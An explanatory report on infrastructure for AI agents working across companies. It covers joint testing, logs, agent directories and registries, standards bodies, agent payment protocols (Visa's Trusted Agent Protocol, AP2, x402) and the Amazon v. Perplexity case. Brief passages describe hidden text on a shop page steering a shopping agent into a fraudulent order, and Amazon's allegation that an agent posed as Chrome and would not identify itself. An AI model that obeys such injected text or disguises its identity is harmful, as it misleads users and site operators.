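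Joint testing can find some of the remaining differences. The companies send sample orders through both systems and compare what each records, including stock, transport and payment entries. A2A's tools, the Inspector and the Integration Testing Kit, help check whether software follows the protocol, but an order can pass those checks and still have the wrong delivery date.

Test results also go out of date when either company changes its model or prompt, so the contract should require notice of these changes. If a company updates its agent weekly and has 50 partners, retesting with each one after every update would take 2,600 tests a year. The company would have to automate most of these and would probably keep joint tests, with staff from both sides, for larger changes.

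### Commitments that one company cannot undo

If A's software makes a mistake halfway through an internal task, A can often restore its database to the earlier state. It can't restore B's database, let alone steel that B has already cut. A2A has a command for cancelling a task, but the command fails once the task has ended. Even if the cancellation succeeds, B may still owe C for the lorry.

Companies can reduce this problem by reserving first and confirming later. Suppose B holds the bearings for A until 17:00, while C holds a lorry for B until 16:00. If A confirms at 16:30, it gets the bearings but may have no transport. B should have asked C to hold the lorry until after 17:00, or given A a deadline before 16:00.

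The contract should also specify which message makes an order binding, how long A can cancel, and who pays if C refuses to release B. These rules divide the loss without preventing it. Reservations also have a drawback for B, which can't sell the bearings to anyone else in the meantime. A rival could reserve B's whole stock with no intention of buying, so B may have to charge for reservations or limit them.

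Some actions cannot be remedied this way. If B's agent sends A's confidential drawings to C, C can delete its copy, but A cannot know whether anyone has read it. Agents should take such steps as late as possible and, if the harm could be serious, only after a person has approved them.

### Logs that end at the company's edge

When the bearings arrive late, A can see what it sent to B and what came back. B can see its own work and its messages to C. No company has the complete record, and each has a reason to present its own part favourably. Ghumare says developers already complain about the lack of a complete record, because a request can pass through several layers of software, each with its own monitoring.

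A2A's task and context IDs help match the records. When several companies form a chain, they all also need to log a common reference and synchronize their clocks. Otherwise A may not be able to tell which of B's many requests to C concerned A's order, or whether a cancellation reached C before the lorry left.

The companies can exchange a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file, so neither company can rewrite a log unnoticed after a dispute begins. A matching hash doesn't show that the original log was accurate or complete. B's agent could have recorded a false production date, or its software could have left out a conversation.

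A dispute clause can specify how long companies must keep their logs, how quickly they must hand them over, whose record counts if two conflict, and who decides the dispute. Companies may resist handing over full logs because these can contain other customers' orders or personal data. An independent examiner could read the logs and disclose only the relevant entries. The examiner's fee would be justified in a dispute over a stopped production line, but not over a late box of bearings.

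In this example, A has no contract with C, so A may have to go to court to get C's logs unless B's contract with C requires C to provide them.

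## Directories of agents and the competition to run them

The manufacturer could order from Acme because it already had Acme's web address. Suppose the bearings crack after a week, and the manufacturer wants a laboratory to test the steel for hydrogen damage. Its agent can describe the test but has no list of laboratories that offer it and no addresses for their agents, so it has to search a directory, a service that lists agents by what they can do.

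*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways for agents to find one another. Most work only if the searching agent already knows the other agent's host. An Agent Card, for example, helps only after the manufacturer has found the laboratory's website. No standard covers search by capability alone.

A directory's operator decides which laboratories the manufacturer sees and in what order. A careless operator might list an impostor under a well-known laboratory's name, and a dishonest one might hide laboratories that don't pay. The manufacturer could compare two directories, but it would still need a reason to trust one of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Who Controls Whether Your AI Agents Can Be Found* therefore treats discovery as a matter of security, national sovereignty and competition as well as technology.

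### A root, registries and resolvers

In September 2026, Zhang, Yao and colleagues, most of them from China's internet registry, which runs the .cn web addresses, published a design for directories of agents. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* models these directories on the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as acme.example into network addresses. The DNS root lists only the organisations that run each ending, such as .com or .cn, and those organisations manage the individual names.

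In the agent version, a root keeps a list of approved registries and announces when one loses its approval. Registries check and list agents. Resolvers copy the listings from all approved registries and answer searches.

To join, the laboratory's agent creates a key pair and sends a registry its public key, its address and a description of its skills. To prove that it controls its domain, steellab.example, the agent adds a value specified by the registry to the domain's DNS records. The registry then issues certificates, records the registration in a log that outsiders can check, and publishes the description. When the manufacturer's agent searches for a hydrogen test, the resolver looks through its own copy of the listings, drops expired and revoked agents, and returns the rest with their certificates.

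Each registry adds its own ending to an agent's existing name. In the paper's example, abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The first part can also come from the agent's number on a platform or its public key. The full name shows which registry did the checking, so the root never has to store data about individual agents.

But the name also ties the agent to its registry. If the root drops the registry, the laboratory has to join another one under a new name, and somebody has to connect its old reputation to that name. A laboratory that joins two registries has two names from the start.

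Agents hold two kinds of certificate. A private issuer, run by one platform or organisation, provides quick and cheap certificates for agents in the same trust domain. For dealings with outsiders, a public issuer authorises an intermediate issuer, which gives certificates to the agents in its domain. The searcher can then choose how much to check:

| Level | What the manufacturer's agent checks | What this can reveal |
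|---|---|---|
| Basic | Both certificates, over a connection on which both sides authenticate | An agent without valid credentials |
| Enhanced | Also the log entry and the certificate's fingerprint | A certificate that somebody has quietly replaced |
| Advanced | Also whether signed DNS records name the same public key | A certificate for a key that the domain's owner never approved |

### What the prototype measured

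Zhang and colleagues ran the root, registry, resolver, log and entry point on separate servers, each with two Intel E5-2650 processors and 32 GB of memory. They used a standard load-testing tool and also tried registration and search on Alibaba Cloud's agent platform.

On average, registration took 58 ms and a search took 25 ms, although the slowest 1% of searches took at least 165 ms. The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second without a noticeable slowdown. At those rates, a billion agents could register in under 15 hours, and the resolver could answer 2.5 billion searches a day. The prototype ran on a processor model from 2012, so computing power is unlikely to limit such a system.

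The average of 58 ms is surprisingly short for a process that includes a domain check. On the open internet, the applicant must publish a DNS record and the registry must find it, which often takes seconds or minutes. The paper also doesn't give the number of agents in the resolver's index, and capability searches usually slow down as an index grows.

None of these tests involved an agent that lied about its skills. The registry standardizes the format of each agent's description of itself, but the 4 ms review step checks only the name. A laboratory that has never tested for hydrogen damage could therefore claim to do so and appear in the results next to one that does so daily. An attacker with one domain can also create any number of subdomains, all of which would pass the domain check. Unless the registry limits subdomains, it could admit a million of them in under a minute at the measured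 rate.

The tests also left out hostile registries. An attacker who captured a registry could list an impostor under steellab.example. The root can drop a captured registry, but only after someone notices the capture, and dropping it also cuts off its honest agents.

The prototype had only one root. If two countries each ran a root, a resolver would have to pick one or combine their lists, and an agent that one root's registries had expelled might remain in good standing under the other. Zhang and colleagues leave large-scale trials and fuller governance to future work. They also acknowledge that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe results.

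### Lessons from web certificates

Website certificates are a partial precedent. Until 2015, most site owners paid an issuer for a certificate and installed it by hand. That year, the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt began to check control of a domain automatically and issue certificates for free. The registry in the Chinese design uses the same checking protocol, ACME.

Let's Encrypt made it cheap for both honest and dishonest sites to prove that they controlled their domain names. By 2017, it had issued thousands of certificates for web addresses containing the word "PayPal", most of them for phishing sites. The certificates were accurate, since visitors were connected to whoever controlled those addresses.

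Issuers can fail too. In 2011, an attacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for google.com that was used to spy on people in Iran. Browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Its customers, including the Dutch government, had to find another issuer.

Google then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Issuers can add certificates to the logs, but nobody can remove them. A domain's owner can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. In 2015, Google used them to discover that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said the certificates were for internal tests. After further problems emerged, Google phased out its Chrome browser's acceptance of Symantec's certificates.

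Similar logs for agents would let the laboratory notice an impostor using its name, if it checked the logs. They wouldn't show that the real laboratory had invented a test result, because its log entry would still be correct. Let's Encrypt could automate its check because software can tell whether someone controls a domain, but checking a laboratory's work takes an expert, a steel sample and probably several days.

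### Designs without one root

An agent with a decentralised identifier (DID) doesn't need a root or registry to name it. The agent's owner creates the DID, which points to a document containing a public key, and the agent proves that it controls the DID by signing a message with the matching private key. Other parties then attach credentials to the DID in a standard format called verifiable credentials. For example, an accreditation body could certify that a DID belongs to a laboratory qualified to test for hydrogen damage.

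The manufacturer still has to trust the accreditation body, so this design lets users choose their own trust anchors but doesn't remove the need for them. It also doesn't solve the problem of search. Jimenez and colleagues describe a directory, run by the networking company Cisco, that spreads its index over many servers. The searcher picks terms from a fixed list of more than 100 skills, learns which servers hold matching records and fetches them. They list no trust mechanism for the directory itself in their comparison, so the searcher has to check the results another way.

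A directory without a root can still turn agents away unfairly. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, claims that outsiders can hold such a gatekeeper to account by recomputing how it used its authority. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run an identity system for agents since March 2026. Under the proposal, it would publish data about the operators that rely on the system and store a fingerprint of the data on several blockchains. Anyone could then check whether five conditions hold:

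- 31 days have passed since the rules were fixed, without a valid veto.
- At least 101 operators have passed a filter for false identities.
- These operators form at least four independent groups.
- No operator has more than 10% of the voting weight.
- No group has more than 33%.

Two operators count as one group if their sets of endorsers overlap by 80% or more. An attacker might avoid this by varying the endorsers. For example, if two false operators have ten endorsers each and share eight, they have twelve in total. Their overlap is 8/12, or 67%, so they count as independent. Other filters might still catch them, but Kroehl notes that nobody has tested the thresholds under attack.

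Recomputing the result can expose a false total, but not false or missing data. The five conditions also concern the operators that rely on the system, and don't show whether the system wrongly refused a particular laboratory. To check that, outsiders would need the laboratory's application and a rule precise enough for them to recompute the decision, such as "accredited laboratories only". A rule against "poor-quality laboratories" would still require judgement.

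MolTrust's registry is also small, with dozens of agents, while Kroehl cites a marketplace with 69,000. One company still runs the registry, and the network-wide check has so far been shown only on a test network.

### Who wants to run the directories

Several of the competing proposals would build on businesses their authors already run. Verisign, which operates the .com registry, proposes adding agent records to the DNS in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026). *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* (2026) comes from Agent Community, a group that is organising a bid to run web addresses ending in .agent.

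A working group that includes Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia has drafted a standard that works more like web search, according to dri.es' *Helping agents discover my site search with Agentic Resource Discovery*. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery* explains that companies would publish a catalogue on their own domain, and independent services would index the catalogues and rank the results. No single registry would control admission, but a popular index could still make a company hard to find by ranking it low.

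### Official rules and standards

Governments and standards bodies have started work too, although little of it is binding so far.

| Body | Work | Legal force | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standards administration | National series on agent interconnection | Guidance, with a plan to make identity codes compulsory | Release in June 2026, pilots to follow |
| IETF | Working group on finding named agents | Voluntary | Approved charter, no standard yet |
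| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | Community group's report on web agents | Voluntary | Draft |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Focus group on trust and identity | None | First meeting planned for November 2026 |
| NIST, the US standards agency | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Public comments in early 2026 |
| WE BUILD, a European consortium | Proposal to use identity wallets | None | Discussion paper |

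China's series, GB/Z 185-2026, goes furthest. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that registration providers check each agent and give it a unique identity code, which they can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. Other parts cover agent descriptions, discovery and tool use.

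SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, written for European companies, warns that compulsory codes would affect access to the Chinese market, since foreign agents operating there might need one. It also predicts that China will propose its protocols to international standards bodies.

The IETF has chosen a much narrower task. Its *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) charters a group to define how to obtain basic public information about an agent on a local network, within an organisation or between cooperating parties. The charter excludes internet-wide search, ranking, identity management and evaluating trust. The group's work would therefore help the manufacturer contact a laboratory it already works with, but not find an unknown one.

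Eric Rescorla, a co-founder of Let's Encrypt, objected in the chat of a July 2026 IETF meeting that the group was solving the easy, DNS-like problem with "no plan to solve anything difficult". Charles Eckel, who reviewed the draft charter for the IETF, thought the narrow scope was helpful because other groups there already work on identity and authorisation.

W3C publishes the standards for DIDs and verifiable credentials. Ciortea (2025) messaged one of its community groups to announce a discussion of how to identify agents and tools, a topic that has its own section in the group's draft report. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

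The ITU, a United Nations agency, set up its group in July 2026 to do preparatory work for later standards. Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks* reports that the group distinguishes an agent's identity from whether it can be expected to stay within approved limits. The group plans benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, which would address conduct more directly than a registry does.

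NIST (2026) asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April.

In Europe, the proposal builds on the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer residents. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* describes how WE BUILD wants to use wallets and verifiable credentials to give agents identities. A person could use a wallet to show that an agent acts for them, but they would still need another way to find a laboratory and test its competence.

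### One directory or several

If these efforts produce incompatible directories, the laboratory has to register with each one and keep every entry up to date. The manufacturer has to search them all or risk missing the best laboratory. If one directory revokes an agent, the others may go on listing it.

Jimenez and colleagues name six formats for describing agents and find no common way to translate between them. Translating directly from each format into every other takes 30 translators, while a common format would reduce that to 12, one in each direction for each of the six. The foundation that hosts A2A had announced a format that would merge two of the six, but had not published a specification when Jimenez and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

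Exchanging entries between directories is also harder than translating them. The Chinese registry could report that it had checked steellab.example, but a European directory might require proof of accreditation. The European directory would then have to repeat the check itself or accept the registry's weaker one.

Even so, there are good reasons to have several directories. A single directory would have the drawbacks of any single hub, including the hub's power over its members. Specialist directories could check what a general one can't, such as a laboratory's accreditation. And companies in China and the United States may never agree to rely on a root that the other country controls.

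Registries must coordinate at least enough to prevent two agents from using the same name, but directories don't have to return the same search results. Several directories could use one naming system and one format for entries while competing on how well they check and rank agents, much as several search engines cover the same web.

### Identifying agents and identifying people

The main privacy objection to agent identities is that they also identify people. If a personal agent uses the same identifier everywhere, that identifier can link the person's activities. Biometric Update reports that the security company Entrust wants to be able to trace an action to a confirmed person and a unique agent. Tracing would help after a fraud, but the same records could show which doctors, lawyers and political groups a person's agent had contacted.

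Directories add another risk because whoever runs the resolver can see what people search for, such as a divorce lawyer, even if they never contact one. The Chinese standard and the basic level of Zhang and colleagues' design require both sides to authenticate, so the customer's agent needs an identity too.

One reply is that directories need to identify only those who offer services. People could search without an account and identify themselves when they place an order. This would make automated abuse harder to block, but the directory could limit the number of searches per connection.

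Agents could also use a new DID for each provider, which makes a person's activities harder to link but makes Sybil attacks easier. The disguised keys that Friedman and Resnick describe would limit such attacks. Wallets can also protect privacy by proving a single fact, for example that the customer is an adult, without revealing the customer's name.

Permanent records also conflict with European law, which in many cases gives people a right to have their personal data erased. If a registry published a plain hash of each identifier, anyone could hash a list of known identifiers and look for matches. Kroehl's design prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation. To erase someone, the registry destroys the key, so the permanent record can no longer be linked to anyone. But in the design's first phase, outside verifiers under contract would also work with the underlying data, so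 they would have to delete their copies too.

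## Shopping agents, merchants and payment networks

A directory can help a personal agent find a shop. Before a sale, however, the shop needs to know that a real customer has agreed to pay, and the customer needs a remedy if the goods never arrive. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have dealt with both problems for human shoppers for decades. They let a tourist from Lisbon buy shoes in Osaka from a shop that has never dealt with the tourist's bank.

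### How card networks work

Suppose 1,000 banks issue cards and a million shops accept them. If every shop needed a contract with every bank, there would be a billion contracts. A card network needs only about a million, because each bank agrees to the network's rules and each shop signs with one bank, its acquirer, which answers to the network for the shop's conduct.

When a customer pays, the shop sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer. The network passes them to the issuer, the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines within seconds. The shop receives the money later, minus fees. If a bank fails to pay what it owes the others, the network covers the loss.

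If the shoes never arrive, the customer complains to the issuer instead of going to court in Osaka. The issuer can start a chargeback, which takes the money back from the acquirer, and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the banks still disagree, the network decides. If the shop has gone bankrupt, the acquirer usually bears the loss, so acquirers have a reason to vet shops before signing them.

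Networks also punish shops whose disputes exceed a set share of their sales, typically 1 to 2%. These shops face fines, and their acquirers may drop them. Mastercard lists dropped shops and their owners for five years, and acquirers must check the list before taking on a new shop. Listing the owners makes it harder for them to start again under a new name. The list resembles the judge's record of unpaid judgments in the model by Milgrom and colleagues.

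The prospect of a refund lets people buy from shops they hardly know. Suppose a pair of shoes costs $112 and is worth $140 to the buyer. The buyer gains $28 if the shop delivers and loses $112 if it doesn't. Without a refund, buying pays on average only if the probability of delivery is above 0.8. If a chargeback recovers the money nine times out of ten, the expected loss from non-delivery falls to $11.20 and the required probability falls to about 0.29.

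### What changes when an agent buys

Online shops and card issuers look for signs of fraud, such as an unfamiliar device or a script that tries hundreds of stolen card numbers. A shopping agent can look much like that script, since it may fill in a form in under a second and never move a mouse. A shop that blocks all automated visitors to keep out thieves therefore also turns away real customers who use agents.

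The shop also no longer sees the buyer place the order. Someone who clicks "Buy" has at least had the price and size on screen. The documentation of AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, argues that existing payment systems assume a human starts each payment on a trusted screen. When an agent pays instead, it is unclear who is liable.

Nishant Kaushik is chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. He says fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators need information on what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

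### Buying a pair of running shoes

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes in size 42, for up to $120 including delivery, by Friday. With the new protocols, the purchase could run like this:

1. The user's device signs a statement of these limits, called a mandate.
2. The agent visits several shops and signs its requests, so that each shop can check which agent is visiting.
3. The agent picks a pair for $112. It and the shop fix the shoes, the price and the delivery date in a signed record.
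4. The agent authorises a payment of $112 linked to that record. The issuer approves it, and the shop sends the shoes.
5. The banks settle through the card network as usual.

The user may be asleep during steps 2 to 5, so the shop and the bank have to get from the signatures the information that the user's clicks would otherwise provide.

### Signed web requests

Web browsers identify themselves to a site with a line of text called the user-agent string, which might include "Chrome/113", but any program can send the same text. Under Web Bot Auth, a set of technical proposals, an agent's developer also signs the agent's web requests. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on these proposals. According to Digital Transactions, American Express also plans to use Web Bot Auth for purchases by agents.

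Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, helped Visa develop the protocol. Its *Securing agentic commerce* gives a sample request in which the signature covers the shop's domain and the page the agent wants. The signature also has a key number, an expiry time one hour after signing, and a nonce, a random string that the agent uses only once.

Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key. If a thief copies the request, it will fail at another shop because the domain doesn't match, and at the same shop because the nonce has already been used. To detect reuse, the shop has to store every nonce until it expires. At 100 signed requests a second, with each nonce valid for an hour, that is 360,000 nonces, which is easy to store.

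In Visa's protocol, an agent signs the customer's details and the payment data separately, so the sample signature doesn't cover them. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information the agent sends: whether it wants to browse or buy, whether its user already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment data. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

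The agent signs all of this information with the same private key, so the additional signatures provide no independent evidence. Anyone who steals the key can forge both the agent's identity and the customer's details. The customer hasn't signed anything at this point, so the shop has only the agent's claim about whom it represents.

Visa's documentation claims that a successful check shows the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The signature supports the first two claims, but the third depends on how well Visa vets agents. A prompt injection on a product page can manipulate even a well-vetted agent, and the agent's signature on the resulting order would still be valid.

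### Mandates

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, addresses what the user wanted by defining a Checkout Mandate for what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate for paying for it. Each mandate has a receipt, and the specification sets out what each party must verify. Separating the mandates could also protect privacy, because the bank needs to know the amount but not purchase details such as shoe size.

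The FIDO Alliance reports that version 0.2 added purchases with no human present. The user gives instructions in advance and the agent acts on them later. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Software can easily check that $112 is below $120 and that the size is 42, but it can't check an instruction such as "comfortable, from a decent shop" in the same way.

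Someone also has to mark the mandate as used, or a faulty agent could buy ten pairs at $112 and stay within the limit each time. The single-use credentials in *Provable Authority* prevent the same problem for companies.

| Signed item | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's web request | An approved key sent this request to this shop | Whether the user wants anything |
| Agent's customer and payment data | The agent attached this data, and nobody changed it | Whether the data belongs to the agent's user |
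| Checkout Mandate | What the user allowed and what the agent chose | Whether the agent chose well |
| Checkout receipt | The shop's response to the order | Whether the right shoes arrive |
| Payment Mandate and receipt | The payment for this particular order | Who gets the money back in a dispute |

In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced a companion specification called Verifiable Intent. It creates what Mastercard calls a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user has authorised, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. Kaushik explains that AP2 standardises how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how others verify that consent as evidence.

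Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents this as a way to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. PaymentsJournal notes that the donation also helps Google stay embedded in the field.

### Who bears the loss

The mandates provide evidence in a dispute, but the outcome depends on the network's rules, the contracts and consumer law. Most of these were written for human buyers, so some of what follows is a guess at how banks and courts will apply them.

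Suppose a fraudulent shop hides text on its page that persuades the agent to pick its $119 shoes. The order is within the limit and every signature is valid. If nothing arrives, the user can dispute the charge as with any other failed delivery, and the acquirer bears the loss if the shop has vanished. But if the shop sends ugly, badly made shoes that match their description, the user may have no claim beyond the shop's returns policy. The user could try to recover the money from the agent's operator, depending on the operator's terms.

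If the shop lies, the mandates help the user. A shop that promised leather and sent plastic could edit its product page afterwards, but it couldn't change a description in the signed record. The issuer would then have good evidence for a chargeback, and the shop would normally pay.

A user might also deny having ordered the shoes. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but this limit does not cover a purchase by someone acting with the cardholder's authority. A valid mandate therefore gives the bank a reason to reject the claim. Without a mandate, the shop usually bears the loss from online fraud, unless the bank authenticated the customer at checkout.

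If a shopping agent spends $150 on a $120 mandate, some party should have noticed the mismatch and stopped the payment. It would make sense for that party to cover the loss, since it could have prevented it most cheaply. But shops and banks can't rely on this until the card networks write it into their rules.

Mandates also cap each user's loss, but not the total across users. If 100,000 agents share a fault and each has a $120 mandate, a fraudulent shop could take up to $12 million before anyone reacts. Its acquirer might no longer hold enough of the shop's money to cover the chargebacks.

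Honest shops could suffer from faulty agents too. Suppose a popular agent orders the wrong size 3% of the time and its users dispute those charges. A shop that sells mostly to this agent's users would exceed the network's dispute limit. The network would have to count disputes by agent as well as by shop. Signed requests make this possible because they show which agent placed each order.

### x402

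Card payments work better for buying shoes than for buying a single web page, because the fee often includes a fixed part of around 30 cents, which is 30 times the price of a one-cent page. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402, a way to pay inside a web request. It is named after the web's 402 error code, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used.

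An agent requests data from a server, and the server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer of that amount, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token meant to be worth one dollar), and repeats the request with the signed transfer attached. The server checks the transfer, or has another company check it, and sends the data once it accepts the payment. Neither side needs an account with the other, and the exchange can take a few seconds.

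The seller gets money that nobody can charge back. The buyer has no issuer to complain to, and no acquirer has vetted the seller. A seller that cheats can also switch to a new payment address for free. Some designs link public ratings to these payments to make up for this.

This hardly matters if the agent loses one cent on bad data and doesn't buy from that seller again. For the $112 shoes, the buyer would again need an 80% chance of delivery. An agent that buys 10,000 worthless pages at a cent each also loses $100, so the user should give it a wallet with only a small balance.

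Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions* reports that the protocol covers Visa's own network at first, and that Visa is working with Coinbase to make it compatible with x402. A shop could then recognise an agent through Visa's registry and take payment in stablecoins, but this recognition wouldn't give the buyer a right to a chargeback.

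### Attaching legal terms

Buyers who pay this way could still agree with the seller on who settles disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private hearings as an alternative to court, backs the Legal Context Protocol as a way for agents to read the terms of a deal. For example, a shop's terms might allow returns for 30 days and send disputes to an arbitrator.

Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration* explains how Visa's protocol could carry such terms, either in one of the signed data objects or in a part of the web request that the signature covers. If the signed text identifies the exact version of the terms, the shop can't replace them after a dispute begins. The page calls these illustrations advisory and invites those in charge of the protocol to publish their own guidance.

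But agreed terms are much weaker than a chargeback. An arbitrator can order a refund but can't take it from the seller's wallet, so the buyer may need a court to enforce the decision. The arbitrator's fee can also exceed the price of the shoes.

### How much agents buy

These protocols have attracted more announcements than evidence of sales. *AP2*, a page by the website-testing company Lumar, rated the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, with no upward trend. It names adopters that use the protocol in trials or behind settings that most customers don't see. Cloudflare claims that agents built with its tools will be able to shop at millions of merchants, but this doesn't show how many purchases agents have made.

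Blockchains make x402 payments easy to count, but the count can badly overstate trade. Someone with two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth until the total has grown by 10,000 payments and $10,000, even though nothing was sold. Developers' test payments also inflate the total. To estimate real trade, an analyst would have to remove payments between wallets with the same owner and check that the rest bought something. Card payments are harder to fake on this scale because every sale incurs a fee and involves a vetted shop, but only the networks and banks can see them.

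### Amazon's case against Perplexity

All of these protocols assume that the shop wants to serve the agent, but Amazon often doesn't. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity, a start-up whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity disguised Comet as Google Chrome and refused repeated requests to identify its agent.

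Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Facebook had won on this ground in a 2016 case against Power Ventures, a company that gathered users' contacts from several social networks. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the appeals court let a platform revoke a company's access even when users had shared their passwords with it.

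On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. She found that Amazon would probably win because the user's permission didn't replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). The appeals court put her order on hold, then overturned it on 4 August.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote for the appeals court that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next. The court relied on a description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which explained that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

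Amazon had argued that the assistant acts on its own, under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number without Apple being the one visiting the shop. Neither view fits perfectly, and Smith conceded that no earlier case matches exactly. But the law against hacking is primarily a criminal law, so the court resolved doubts against liability. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals for helping the agent get in.

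Smith also found little evidence of harm. Amazon's expert described several security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon's. The court added that the order would have limited consumers' choice.

The decision covers only what "access" means under these two laws, on the facts before the court. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and whether it might control the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

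On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then rewrote its complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the new version relies more on contract law and, for the first time, accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a claim that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

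At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge suggested that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge has since dismissed part of Amazon's amended complaint but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling means only that these claims could succeed if Amazon proves its allegations, which it still has to do.

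### Whether a site may refuse a user's agent

Amazon has meanwhile used its own terms and technology against a much larger company. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse fails to identify itself, collects account data and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta claimed in its launch announcement that Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use passwords without seeing them.

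Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A shop may have good reasons to refuse agents. It has to deal with complaints when an agent buys the wrong thing, and an attack on an agent with access to a customer's account can expose their address and order history.

Shops also have commercial reasons to block agents. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Agents can skip its adverts and sponsored listings. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025. Perplexity argues that if a site's refusal is enough to bar an agent, any platform can shut out rival agents regardless of what its users want. It called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep Amazon's customers from using Comet, in a statement quoted in The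 Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

Whether a shop should be able to refuse an agent depends partly on whether the agent is more like a browser or a delivery app. Comet runs on the user's computer, in a window where the user can watch it, so it can reasonably be called a browser. An agent that keeps a customer's passwords and shops while the customer is away looks more like a separate service. The technical difference matters little to a customer who only wants to buy something, but the same rule may not suit both kinds of agent.

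Identification is a separate issue, but in practice a shop's right to refuse agents affects it. Smith notes that if Comet had announced its agent in the user-agent string, Amazon could have blocked it. An honest agent therefore loses access, while one that poses as Chrome gets in. Signed requests make this worse for honest agents, because they let a shop block those agents more reliably without exposing an agent that omits the signature and behaves like a person.

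One compromise would require agents to identify themselves but let shops refuse them only for specified reasons, such as fraud or poor security. Agents would have less to lose by being honest about who they are. But someone would have to judge whether a refusal was about security, and large shops could make their security requirements hard for rivals to meet.

Shops can also act against the customers themselves, though a shop that suspends customers loses their orders. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* predicts that platforms will rely more on terms of service and technical barriers after the August decision. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon first suspended customers' accounts, then reversed the suspensions. The IAPP article suggests that acting against users may be more legally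 appropriate, since a principal is generally responsible for an agent's conduct.

### The power of the payment networks

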